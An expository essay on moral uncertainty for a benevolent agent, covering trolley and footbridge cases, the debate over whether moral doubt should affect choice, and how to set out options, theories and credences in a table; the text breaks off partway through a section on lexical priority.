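# Moral uncertainty and the benevolent agent: how to choose when views of the good conflict

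## What benevolence leaves undecided

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles, including what is good and what one person may do to another for the sake of it. Philosophers who study it ask how someone should act while uncertain. The problem is clearest in a benevolent agent, one whose only aim is to do what is good for others. Such an agent avoids the selfishness behind much ordinary wrongdoing, but it can still not know what the good consists of, how to share it out when there is too little, or whether it may harm one person to help several others.

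In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Suppose its members know exactly what the tax would do. People alive now would be worse off, because they would produce less and consume less oil and coal. People in the future would on balance be better off, because the climate would change more slowly. But the members don't know how to weigh one group against the other. If they wish both groups well, that adds to the difficulty, because a government that cared only about people now alive could easily decide to reject the tax.

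Philosophers separate this kind of doubt from empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about non-moral facts, such as what an act will cause. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, with £20 to spend on either a restaurant meal or bed nets against malaria. If she is unsure how many nets the money buys, her uncertainty is empirical. But even if she learns that it buys four nets, which will protect eight children for two years, she may still not know whether she has to give up the meal, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, and it would remain even if she knew all the non-moral facts. The usual measure is credence, a degree of belief in a claim or theory, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Alice's credences need not be exact, and MacAskill and colleagues think their arguments would work just as well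 with vague ones.

### The runaway tram

Most of the argument about harming one person to help others is between two families of theory. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. On this view, a death is equally bad whoever causes it and however they do so. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights matter in themselves, so an act can be wrong even when it has the best results. Many deontologists believe in constraints, which are rules against treating a person in certain ways even when doing so would bring about more good overall. Some constraints are absolute. An absolute constraint against killing innocent people would forbid killing one to save any number of others. Other constraints give way once enough is at stake. A deontologist can care about results as much as anyone while accepting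 that constraints limit what she may do to achieve them.

The runaway tram case that philosophers now use to test these theories began as a passing example in an argument about abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) examines a principle that Catholic writers rely on, under which one may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not aim at. Foot compares two stories that each trade one life for five. In the first, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he takes. People say without hesitation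 that the driver should steer towards the one man, but most of them are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

Foot had once thought the Catholic principle explained this, but she changed her mind. She now relied on the difference between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, and he should not injure one person to help others, because the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. The same distinction applies in medicine. If a scarce drug can save either one patient who needs the whole dose or five who each need a fifth of it, the doctors should treat the five. But they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if that would save several people.

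Foot also asked her readers to treat the deaths as certain, so that they would have only the moral question to disagree about. Otherwise a difference between the cases might mislead them. In real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive, and the driver would not then jump down and kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs his victim to die.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander. In her version the driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman instead of five. This change raises a problem for Foot's view. If the bystander does nothing, he kills no one and only lets five people die, but if he throws the switch, he kills one. Thomson took Foot to hold that killing one is worse than letting five die, which implies that the bystander must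 not throw the switch, but Thomson thought that he may.

The next case is the footbridge, which Thomson had first described in 1976, according to Lillehammer in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. You are standing on a bridge over the track, and the trolley is heading for five workmen beyond it. The only thing heavy enough to stop it is a very large man leaning over the railing next to you. If you push him, he dies and the five live. Everybody Thomson asked said that you may not push him.

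The numbers are the same as in the tram case, so something else must explain the difference. Thomson argued against the natural explanation, which is that pushing the man uses him, while the workman on the side track is merely unlucky. In her counterexample, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the workman's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman on the track, just as you need the man on the bridge, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She proposed instead that one may shift an existing threat from more people onto fewer, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe a stringent right. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself wrong anyone, whereas shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. She admitted that it was not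 clear to her why morality should include exactly this exemption.

Thomson later gave up even the claim that the bystander may turn the trolley. Kamm (2024) traces the change of view to a 2008 paper, "Turning the Trolley". According to a study guide from Oxford University Press, the argument adds a third option, in which the bystander turns the trolley onto himself. This would be admirable but not morally required. If he turns it onto the workman instead, he makes someone else bear the burden of his good deed, which is unacceptable. And if that is unacceptable when he has three options, it seems no better when he has two. A reply, *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, defends the opposite conclusion while conceding that no solution is uncontroversial. The step from three options to two looks open to attack, because a bystander who can sacrifice himself is in a different position from one who can't,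 and arguably only the first is shifting his own burden onto someone else.

### Two benevolent agents on the bridge

Suppose two benevolent agents are standing on the footbridge. They agree that the trolley will kill five people if nobody acts, and that the only way to stop it is to push the large man onto the track, which will kill him. Neither knows any of the six people or stands to gain anything.

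One is a utilitarian who thinks they should push the man, because five families are about to lose someone and pushing him would reduce that to one. To her, refusing looks like putting their own moral purity ahead of four lives. The other believes in a constraint against killing. In her view, the man has threatened nobody and they have no right to sacrifice him. She may add Foot's point that people who will do anything to reduce the number of victims are at the mercy of bad men, because a tyrant can get them to torture one prisoner by threatening to torture five. Neither is less caring than the other. They would still disagree if they knew the man's weight, the condition of the brakes and when the trolley would arrive, because their disagreement isn't about those facts.

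Real philosophers disagree in the same way. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions. The results at PhilPapers show that, of the 1,740 who answered the footbridge question, 56% leaned towards not pushing and 22% towards pushing, while 9% were undecided and about 5% thought there was no fact of the matter. Opinion leaned the other way on the bystander's switch, with about 67% for switching and 21% against in PhilPapers' weighted figures.

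So Thomson's "everybody" was too strong, although she asked whether one *may* push, while the survey asked what one *ought* to do. Someone could think pushing is permissible but not required. Philosophers also disagree about the theories. In the 2009 edition of the survey, whose figures Maclean's printed, 26% of 931 philosophers leaned towards deontology and 24% towards consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A head count can't show who is right, but it does make it hard to attribute the disagreement to ignorance of the arguments, or of the facts, since the case stipulates them.

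### Four ways to be stuck

The two agents on the bridge are each sure of their own theory. A benevolent agent may instead be unsure what to do. This can happen for any of four reasons, which call for different remedies.

A benevolent agent may be unsure which moral theory is true. A third person on the footbridge might find both of the others persuasive and split her credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. She assumes there is a right answer that she hasn't found. More reflection might help, but she has no time for it. She needs a rule for acting on divided credence. She also needs a view on whether the four extra deaths matter more under utilitarianism than the killing does under the other theory, if that comparison makes sense at all.

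Or she may be certain of the theory but find that it contains several values. For example, a trustee with a legacy to spend on her town may be certain that welfare and beauty both matter for their own sake. She can pay for a clinic or save a medieval church. If the true theory included a rate of exchange between welfare and beauty, she could add up the value of each option and compare the totals. If it includes no such rate, it may be that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either. MacAskill and colleagues allow for theories of this kind, which rank some pairs of options but not others. A rule for divided credence won't help the trustee, because she is certain of her theory. More research won't help if there is nothing left to discover, as may be the case. She needs an account of how to choose reasonably between options that the true theory does not rank.

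Moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard such as a society's, raises a different problem. Suppose one society's standard forbids pushing the man and its neighbour's requires it, and a traveller from the first society is standing on a bridge in the second. If relativism is true, "pushing is wrong" is true by the standard she grew up with and false by the local one. She can know this and still not know what to do, because she has to work out which standard applies to her, or whether anything settles that. Differences between societies do not by themselves show that relativism is true. In a survey of cross-cultural trolley experiments that Lillehammer summarises, Natalie Gold found limited and mixed evidence that moral judgements vary with culture. Gold accepts that such variation is compatible with some cultures grasping the moral facts better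 than others, but she leans towards reading it as support for the view that people in some sense construct morality.

The last difficulty is that the people affected by a choice may disagree with it. In June 1944 Germany began firing V1 flying bombs at London, and most of them landed a few miles south of the centre. According to *Would You Kill the Fat Man?* (Edmonds, 2014), British intelligence saw that double agents could send false reports of where the bombs were landing, so that the Germans would leave their aim uncorrected or shift it further south. This would save lives in the crowded centre but endanger people in the suburbs. Herbert Morrison, the minister for home security, objected to politicians "playing God", but Churchill overruled him. A scientific adviser estimated that the deception may have saved as many as 10,000 lives, though historians dispute how well it worked. The adviser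 had parents in south London and was confident that they would have approved. But MI5 destroyed the false reports because it expected the residents of south London to disapprove.

Even if Churchill had been certain of his moral theory, and right, he would still have had to explain what entitled him to settle the matter for people who might have rejected his reasoning. An agent in that position needs a fair way of deciding with others, or on their behalf, and greater confidence in her own theory does not give her one. She should sometimes treat her neighbours' objections as evidence that she is mistaken, but the neighbours may also be asking for a say in the decision.

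### Probable opinions, abortion and Lockhart

Of the four, doubt about which moral view is true has been a practical problem the longest. Catholic theologians worked on it for centuries because learned authorities contradicted one another and believers still had to know what they were allowed to do. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Spanish Dominican, gave the classic permissive answer that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" meant that the arguments or authorities behind an opinion were good enough for prudent people to accept it, not that the opinion had a numerical probability.

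Jansenists and Jesuits disagreed about this issue in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive, holding for instance that one may act if the principle permitting the action is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. This test is still stricter than Medina's. Blaise Pascal attacked the permissive side in his *Provincial Letters* of 1657, complaining that it led to moral laxity.

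Neither position helps an agent much on the footbridge. The Jansenists' cautious rule works when one of the options is morally safe, as abstaining often is. On the bridge, pushing may be murder and standing still may be a failure to save five people, so a strict Jansenist would have to avoid both. The Jesuit rule allows either course when the two opinions are equally probable, so it doesn't help the agent choose.

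Secular philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, again prompted by abortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists papers on moral uncertainty about abortion by Greenwell (1977) and Pfeiffer (1985), and more general discussions by Hudson (1989) and Gracely (1996). Abortion raises the question because a person can know all the biology of a pregnancy and still doubt whether the fetus has a right to life. She then has to ask how much a risk of violating that right should count against the burdens of avoiding it. Philosophers began to give the problem sustained attention after Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), but the field remained small for some time. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues could find only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length.

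The agent first has to decide whether her moral doubt should affect the choice at all, since some philosophers deny that it should. If it should, she sets out her options, the theories she takes seriously and her credence in each, then chooses a rule for combining them. Before acting on the answer, she checks it and considers whether she would do better to wait and learn more. She may then find that her difficulty comes from plural values, a relative standard, or the people who will have to live with what she does, rather than from doubt about theories.

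## Whether moral doubt should affect the choice

An agent who doubts what morality requires could let her doubt affect what she does, for example by refusing to do something she thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being murder. Some philosophers think this would be a mistake. In their view, what she should do depends on the moral truth and on her beliefs about non-moral facts, not on her opinions about morality. *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021) calls these philosophers "Excluders". If they are right, a benevolent agent has no use for a rule that combines rival moral theories.

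### What "should" can mean

Both sides accept that a person can do what she should in one sense but not in another. The standard example is a case Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

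In the objective sense of "should", Jill should prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, because that would be best for John. But she can't follow this advice, and people would blame her for prescribing B even if it happened to cure him. So there has to be another sense in which she should prescribe A. This sense is subjective if it depends on what Jill believes, and prospective if it depends on what her evidence supports. The two can differ if she has misread her evidence.

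The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts numbers on the case: +100 for a complete cure, +90 for a partial one and −100 for John's death. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure. To find the expected value of each drug, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

- Drug A: (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 90) = 90
- Drug B or drug C: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0

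By choosing A, Jill gives up a chance of 10 extra points to avoid an equal chance of losing 190. B would be the better choice only if she were more than 95% sure that it was the cure.

Jill knows that drug A is second best, because one of the other two drugs would do more for John whatever the facts are. If a person in doubt should always do what is most likely to be objectively best, then Jill should never choose drug A. That rule can't be right, because it ignores how much worse than the best an option might turn out to be.

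The reason for accepting A doesn't depend on a skin complaint being minor. It also applies when lives are at stake, as in the Miners case, which philosophers usually credit to Derek Parfit and which resembles an example Donald Regan gave in 1980. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts as floodwater rises, and the rescuers think either shaft equally likely. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, but if they block the wrong one, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the miner lowest down drowns. Blocking a shaft at random saves five miners on average, while blocking neither is certain to save nine. The rescuers should leave both shafts open, even though they know that one miner will die and that a better-informed rescuer could save everyone.

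### From doubtful drugs to doubtful morals

Jill and the rescuers are unsure only about non-moral facts. Philosophers also describe a "super-subjective" sense of "should", which depends on the agent's moral beliefs as well as her other beliefs. Excluders deny that this sense matters.

MacAskill and colleagues defend it with a moral version of the drug case. Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would save her but leave her with a disability, at 50 points of welfare. Giving it all to Charlotte would cure her completely, at 100 points. If Susan splits the vial, both will survive at 49 points each. She is certain that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The totals are as follows.

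| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both moral views. MacAskill and colleagues still think she should split it, because either alternative risks a serious wrong. They point out that this "should" must differ in meaning from the "should" in the two views. Otherwise her conclusion would contradict both views and she would have to give them up, which she clearly doesn't have to do.

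In their other example, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is permissible whichever view is true, while the foie gras may be wrong. If she has any reason not to order the foie gras, then her moral doubt makes some difference to what she should choose. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this kind of case to an asteroid that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping out humanity. Everyone would agree to spend a million dollars on deflecting it, though the money would almost certainly be wasted. He asks whether a small chance that some practice is gravely wrong could justify precautions in the same way.

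### Whether false beliefs excuse

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, thinks these comparisons go wrong because they treat two kinds of risk alike. She describes a police officer, Barbara, who shoots badly and has promised to practise. Barbara is 90% sure that the shooting range is empty, but there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara obviously should not fire. Harman also describes Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to speeches by a conservative who thinks it gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, Bob now gives this view a credence of 10%. The speeches have not changed his mind about any non-moral fact, and he still knows that women are not inherently worse drivers.

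If moral doubt should affect choices the way empirical doubt does, Bob should break his promise if the conservative view makes keeping it a grave enough wrong. Harman thinks Bob should keep it, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't, even if she knew his reasons. It is wrong for Barbara to fire because she might kill someone, whatever she believes about the wrongness of killing.

Harman can also explain cases in which moral doubt seems to call for caution. In one, an American slaveholder in the early 1800s is 90% sure that he has a duty to beat his slaves when they disobey, but abolitionist speeches have left him thinking there is a 10% chance that this is deeply wrong. He should stop, but according to Harman the reason is that he is beating captive people who work for him without pay. He would have the same reason even if he had never heard an abolitionist speak.

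Harman's main argument starts from the claim that a person is blameworthy for an act only if, subjectively, they should not have done it. A woman who gives her dying husband poison, with every reason to think it is the cure, is not to blame for poisoning him. Harman also describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at stake. If his moral beliefs help determine what he subjectively should do, he subjectively should kill them, and he is no more to blame than the wife is. But Harman thinks Max is as clear a case of a blameworthy person as one could find, so she concludes that moral beliefs do not determine what people subjectively should do.

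Harman thinks Max is to blame for the killings themselves. She finds it far too lenient to blame him only for thinking so badly about ethics, because he knew he was killing innocent people, whereas the wife didn't know she was giving her husband poison. She also doubts that his thinking must have been careless. Ethics is hard, and he may have thought about it as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him and decided that his critics had fallen for a "wimpy" morality. On her account, people are blameworthy when they do wrong because they care too little about the things that actually matter, such as other people's lives, and Max's false belief is one more sign that he cares too little.

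Sepielli accepts much of this. He agrees that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was confident in his moral views. He thinks blame depends on how well grounded a person's confidence is, so a theory of moral uncertainty should use what he calls epistemic probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone believes. He uses the example of the footbridge, where one reason for thinking it wrong to push the man is the Catholic principle about intended and foreseen harm that Foot examined. If that principle is false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push him, but not certain, because pushing him may be wrong for another reason.

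Under this revision, Bob should teach Sue to drive if the speeches raised his credence to 10% without giving him any good reason to take them seriously. Harman considers revisions of this kind and is not satisfied. If a person can have good grounds for a terrible moral view, perhaps because everyone he trusts holds it, then Max might have good grounds too, and she would still blame him. Here she grants her opponents that such grounds are possible, but elsewhere she has entertained the idea that nobody could be justified in being certain of such a view. If that is so, the revised theory never excuses Max. Her objection therefore has most force against people who think that the evidence could support a terrible moral view.

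MacAskill and colleagues also deny that certainty alone excuses anyone, citing Hitler as an example. But Susan has taken in all the relevant facts and arguments and still can't tell which option is right, so they think she deserves praise for avoiding the serious risk. Their answer covers people who have done their best, whereas Harman's Max has only thought about ethics an ordinary amount. Harman's examples are also persuasive partly because almost everyone can see that Max is wrong. Philosophers disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge, and it is much harder to believe that the mistaken ones must care too little about human life.

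### The conscientious agent

Harman leaves her opponents another reply, which is to deny that their "should" has anything to do with blame. MacAskill and colleagues come close to this when they say what it would be rational for a morally conscientious person to do. Such a person tries hard to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. We can apply ordinary decision theory to these preferences and her credences to work out which choice suits them best.

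The view that moral doubt should affect choice assesses a person by how well her choices fit her moral beliefs. Excluders, who reject this view, assess her by whether she cares about what really matters. MacAskill and colleagues think both assessments are legitimate and can differ. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps his friend escape from slavery while convinced that doing so is wrong. His compassion is directed at what really matters, but he acts against his conscience.

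Harman doubts that we learn anything worth knowing from the inside assessment. She compares it to asking what Nora should believe about the age of the Earth if she considers only Tom's testimony that it is 6,000 years old and ignores the scientific consensus. This comparison seems unfair to Susan, who ignores nothing she knows. Another of Harman's examples is harder to answer. Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one. Even when she sees that it leads to some conclusion, she shouldn't believe that conclusion, because her confidence in the method doesn't make the method any better. Likewise, a person's confidence in a bad moral theory doesn't give her a good reason to act on it. Anyone who defends the conscientious agent has to grant that such an agent may follow her conscience faithfully and do something terrible.

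In "Running Risks Morally" (2014), Brian Weatherson objects that the conscientious agent wants the wrong thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, anyone who adjusts her behaviour to her credences in moral principles must want to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson calls this a fetish because it replaces concern for what makes acts right with concern for rightness itself. A good friend visits you in hospital because you are lonely, and it would be disappointing to learn that she came because visiting had the best chance of being right. The charge is especially awkward for a benevolent agent, because if she refuses to push the man on the grounds that it might be wrong, she invites the utilitarian's complaint about moral purity.

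Weatherson supports his view with an example about self-interest. A man could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful but that it won't move him. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway, and he would lose nothing by stopping. Weatherson thinks the man makes no mistake if he walks straight home. If people may ignore doubts about what is good for them, it is not obvious why they should act on doubts about what is right.

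MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit takes time the man could spend on something he enjoys. If he instead had two equally long and easy routes home, and one went past great architecture, he might as well take that one. They also imagine a woman who can't decide whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She could live entirely for one or the other, or she could have almost all of both by giving up one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. Most people would advise the middle course, though it is second best on either view of what is good for her.

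MacAskill and colleagues respond to the charge of fetishism by arguing that one can care about both rightness and other people. Someone who cared only about rightness would be a poor sort of person, but so would someone who had no concern for it, because learning that she had been acting wrongly would not move her to change what she cares about. Weatherson himself allows that it is not fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. MacAskill and colleagues build on this concession. Suppose two theories agree that compassion is a virtue, but one counts machismo as a virtue and the other counts it as a vice. A person can choose the compassionate act over the macho one just to avoid the risk of a vice, without caring about rightness as such. Sepielli made a similar point in 2016.

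The doubter on the footbridge can explain herself in the same way. The large man may have a claim against her using his life, and the needs of the five may outweigh it. She is worried about six people, and she can say so without using the word "wrong". When she asks which claim is more likely to prevail, she does show some interest in the moral truth, whatever it is, but it is hard to see how anyone could think about an ethical problem without that interest.

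### Hedden's case against any rule

Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty is bound to fail. The most natural proposal extends Jill's calculation from outcomes to moral theories, so that the agent weights the value each theory assigns to an act by her credence in that theory. This requires her to compare how much is at stake on different theories, and Hedden thinks the problem of how to do so is insoluble. Weatherson adds that the agent could be just as unsure about the rule as about the theories.

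Hedden also thinks such a theory is less needed here than in Jill's case. Some non-moral facts cannot be known even in principle, and a person who is ignorant of them through no fault of her own has an excuse. But people can in principle discover moral truths, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. "Do what is right" may therefore be better advice for a morally uncertain person than "prescribe the cure" is for Jill.

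But a truth that is accessible in principle may be inaccessible in practice, particularly when there is as little time as the trolley allows. Suppose a nurse has to work out a dose in her head. The answer follows from figures in front of her, but she doesn't trust her arithmetic, and too large a dose would be fatal. She should give a smaller dose that she knows is safe. An Excluder could respond that her doubt about the sum makes her unsure of an ordinary fact, whether the patient will survive. That is a real difference between the nurse and the agent on the bridge, but an Excluder who relies on it needs more than the accessibility of moral truth to support the argument.

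The other half of Hedden's case, that stakes can't be compared across moral theories, doesn't require anyone to ignore moral doubt either. Jane can order the risotto without comparing stakes, since it is no worse than the foie gras on any view she takes seriously. A rule that covered only choices like hers would be limited but workable. Some philosophers who agree with Hedden that the comparisons are impossible, such as Edward Gracely, conclude that people should follow the theory they find most likely. That rule requires no comparison of stakes, and it still makes the right choice depend on the agent's moral beliefs.

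### Choosing what is certain to be worse

When a person's beliefs about the facts depend on her beliefs about morality, the Excluders' view sometimes requires an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Podgorski (2020) argues in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* that existing views on both sides give unacceptable results in such cases.

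An invented example shows how this can happen. A warehouse is on fire, and Lena can save either a sealed crate or a small painted medicine chest. She has 50% credence that only welfare matters and 50% that only beauty matters. The chest is worth 10 either way. The crate contains either medicines, worth 100 in welfare and nothing in beauty, or paintings, worth 100 in beauty and nothing in welfare. Lena is certain that a spiteful packer, who knew the moral truth, filled the crate with whichever of these is worthless. So she can be sure that the crate is worth nothing and that she ought to save the chest.

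Suppose that only welfare in fact matters. An Excluder sets Lena's moral doubt aside and applies the true theory to her beliefs about the crate. Lena thinks the crate is equally likely to contain medicines or paintings, so its expected value is 50, compared with 10 for the chest. The Excluder concludes that Lena should save the crate, even though she is certain it is worthless.

Lena can take moral doubt into account and still make this mistake. Each theory gives the crate an expected value of 50, so if she averages the two, she will also get 50. To avoid the mistake, she has to ask what the crate would contain if each theory were true. If only welfare matters, it contains paintings, and if only beauty matters, it contains medicines, so either way it is worth nothing. Podgorski proposes a repair to the theory that only people who think moral doubt matters can use.

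*Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* defends the Excluders. It concedes that the published arguments of this kind are not the strongest, but argues that Excluders can escape the stronger ones too. One escape would be to use the beliefs Lena would have about the crate if she were sure of the true theory. She would then expect it to contain paintings and would save the chest. But the view would no longer be about what Lena should do given her actual beliefs about the crate, and that was a large part of its appeal.

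### What each side must accept on the footbridge

The person on the bridge is evenly split between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent. Excluders hold that, regardless of her doubt, she should push the man if utilitarianism is true and stand still if the prohibition is true. She can follow this advice only by luck or by resolving her doubt before the trolley arrives. Excluders must also accept that she may be blameworthy even if she has thought about the problem as honestly as anyone could. If utilitarianism is true and she holds back because she fears committing murder, Harman's account suggests that she cared too little about the five.

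People who think moral doubt matters have to accept something at least as uncomfortable. If the agent were confident enough of utilitarianism, she should, in their sense of "should", push the man, even if doing so is in fact murder. They can avoid some of these results by adopting Sepielli's view that only well-grounded confidence counts. But then the agent can't simply rely on her credences, because she may be wrong about how well grounded they are. They also need a rule for weighing the two theories against each other, and Harman uses a case much like the footbridge to show how hard one is to find.

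Harman insists that she is answering the same question as her opponents, which is how a person should act given everything she believes. Her argument about blame is a strong warning to people who are sure of themselves, but it gives less help to someone who is still deciding. For that person, the examples of Susan and Jane are better evidence that doubt should count. The footbridge case is harder than either of those because the doubter has no safe option, like Jane's risotto, and no compromise, like splitting the drug. If she had a middle option that was second best on both theories but disastrous on neither, an Excluder would have to tell her never to take it.

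## Setting out the options, theories and credences

Suppose the agent on the footbridge does have a middle option. The large man is wearing a heavy pack. If she snatches it and throws it onto the track, it will slow the trolley enough for three of the five workmen to escape, and the man will suffer nothing worse than a wrenched shoulder. She can now let five people die, slow the trolley with the pack so that only two die, or push the man so that only he dies. After more thought, she has also moved from an even split to a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory.

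To compare the options, she can draw up a table with a row for each option and a column for each theory.

| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.6) | Deontology (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 3 | −1 |
| Push | 4 | −10 |

The table shows the three-option footbridge case. Each number is an option's choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for it according to the theory at the head of the column. The utilitarian numbers are the net lives saved compared with waiting, ignoring the sore shoulder: three for the pack, and five minus one for the push. The deontological theory is strict. It holds that robbing and hurting the man is a minor wrong even when three lives depend on it, and that killing him is ten times worse. It therefore ranks the options in the opposite order to utilitarianism. Deontologists whose constraints are not absolute might well let her take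 the pack.

The numbers are only illustrative. When the agent puts both columns on one scale, she assumes that a point in one is worth a point in the other. She still has to defend that assumption, because the deontological column would describe the same theory equally well if it read 0, −100 and −1,000.

She can also go wrong in listing the options. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the options are mutually exclusive and cover everything the agent could do. If she had listed only Wait and Push, she would have faced a starker dilemma than the real one, and no rule could have selected the pack. She also has to get the facts right. If the pack might miss the track, each cell for that option should hold the gamble's value under the relevant theory, calculated from the facts as they would be if that theory were true. Lena needed the same precaution with the crate in the burning warehouse.

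### What a theory has to supply

Utilitarianism suits a table of numbers because it already involves adding up welfare. Other theories provide less information about how options differ. MacAskill and colleagues sort theories by how much of this information they provide, using terms from measurement theory.

An ordinal theory ranks the options but doesn't measure how far apart they are. If the deontological theory were ordinal, it would rank waiting first, taking the pack second and pushing last. The agent could then write the column as 0, −1, −10 or as 0, −9, −10, since any numbers that preserve this ranking would do.

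An interval-scale theory also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between options. In the table's column, the gap between Wait and Push is ten times the gap between Wait and Slow. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent can multiply every number by the same positive amount and add a constant without changing the theory, so 20, 18, 0 describes it as well as 0, −1, −10. A ratio-scale theory also has a true zero, which makes it meaningful to call one option twice as choiceworthy as another.

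She can find the gaps by asking how a theory ranks risky options. Suppose that, on the deontological theory, taking the pack is exactly as bad as running a 10% risk of killing the man. If Wait is 0 and Slow is −1, then Push must be −10, because 0.1 × −10 = −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general result of this kind from decision theory. If a theory's verdicts on risky options meet certain conditions, there is a set of numbers on which the permissible options are always those with the highest expected value, even if the theory itself mentions no numbers.

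Many theories don't seem to meet the conditions. A Kantian asks whether an act satisfies or violates the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and does not claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. A Kantian column for the footbridge might be "permitted, forbidden, forbidden". If the agent replaced these words with 1, 0 and 0, she would add the claim that robbing the man is exactly as wrong as killing him, which a Kantian need not accept. Commonsense morality falls in between, since most people think some wrongs are worse than others but rarely say by how much. A theory with incomparable values, like the one that left the trustee unable to choose between a clinic and a church, doesn't even rank every pair of options.

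MacAskill and colleagues respond by looking for a different rule for each kind of information, instead of forcing every theory into the same form. This seems better than inventing numbers, but the agent still has to judge which kind of theory she has. For example, a deontologist who says that killing is "much worse" than theft has told her more than how the two rank, but not how many times worse killing is.

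### Putting a number on a prohibition

An absolute prohibition on killing the innocent is harder to enter in a table when the agent's options involve risk. Anyone who drives a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, but it would be absurd to forbid the trip. So even an absolutist needs a view about how much risk is too much.

The simplest view sets a threshold, for instance by forbidding any act with at least a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Choosing 0.1% over 0.2% is hard to justify. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a further problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and a sniper can prevent this only by shooting them. She may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but not an innocent one who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier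 has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either one, but she may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%. Judging each shot separately would allow her to kill both skiers with two bullets, but not with one bullet that hits them both.

Some deontologists reply that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. Michael Huemer objects that it would then be better to expose each person in a crowd to a risk just under the threshold than to expose one person to a risk just over it, even if someone in the crowd is almost sure to be badly hurt.

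Other proposals build the prohibition into the numbers themselves. One gives it lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Each option gets a pair of numbers. The left-hand number is −1 if the act violates the prohibition and 0 if it doesn't, and the right-hand number measures everything else, such as lives saved. For a theory whose only constraint is against killing, the footbridge options would be:

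- Wait: (0, 0)
- Slow: (0, 3)
- Push: (−1, 4)

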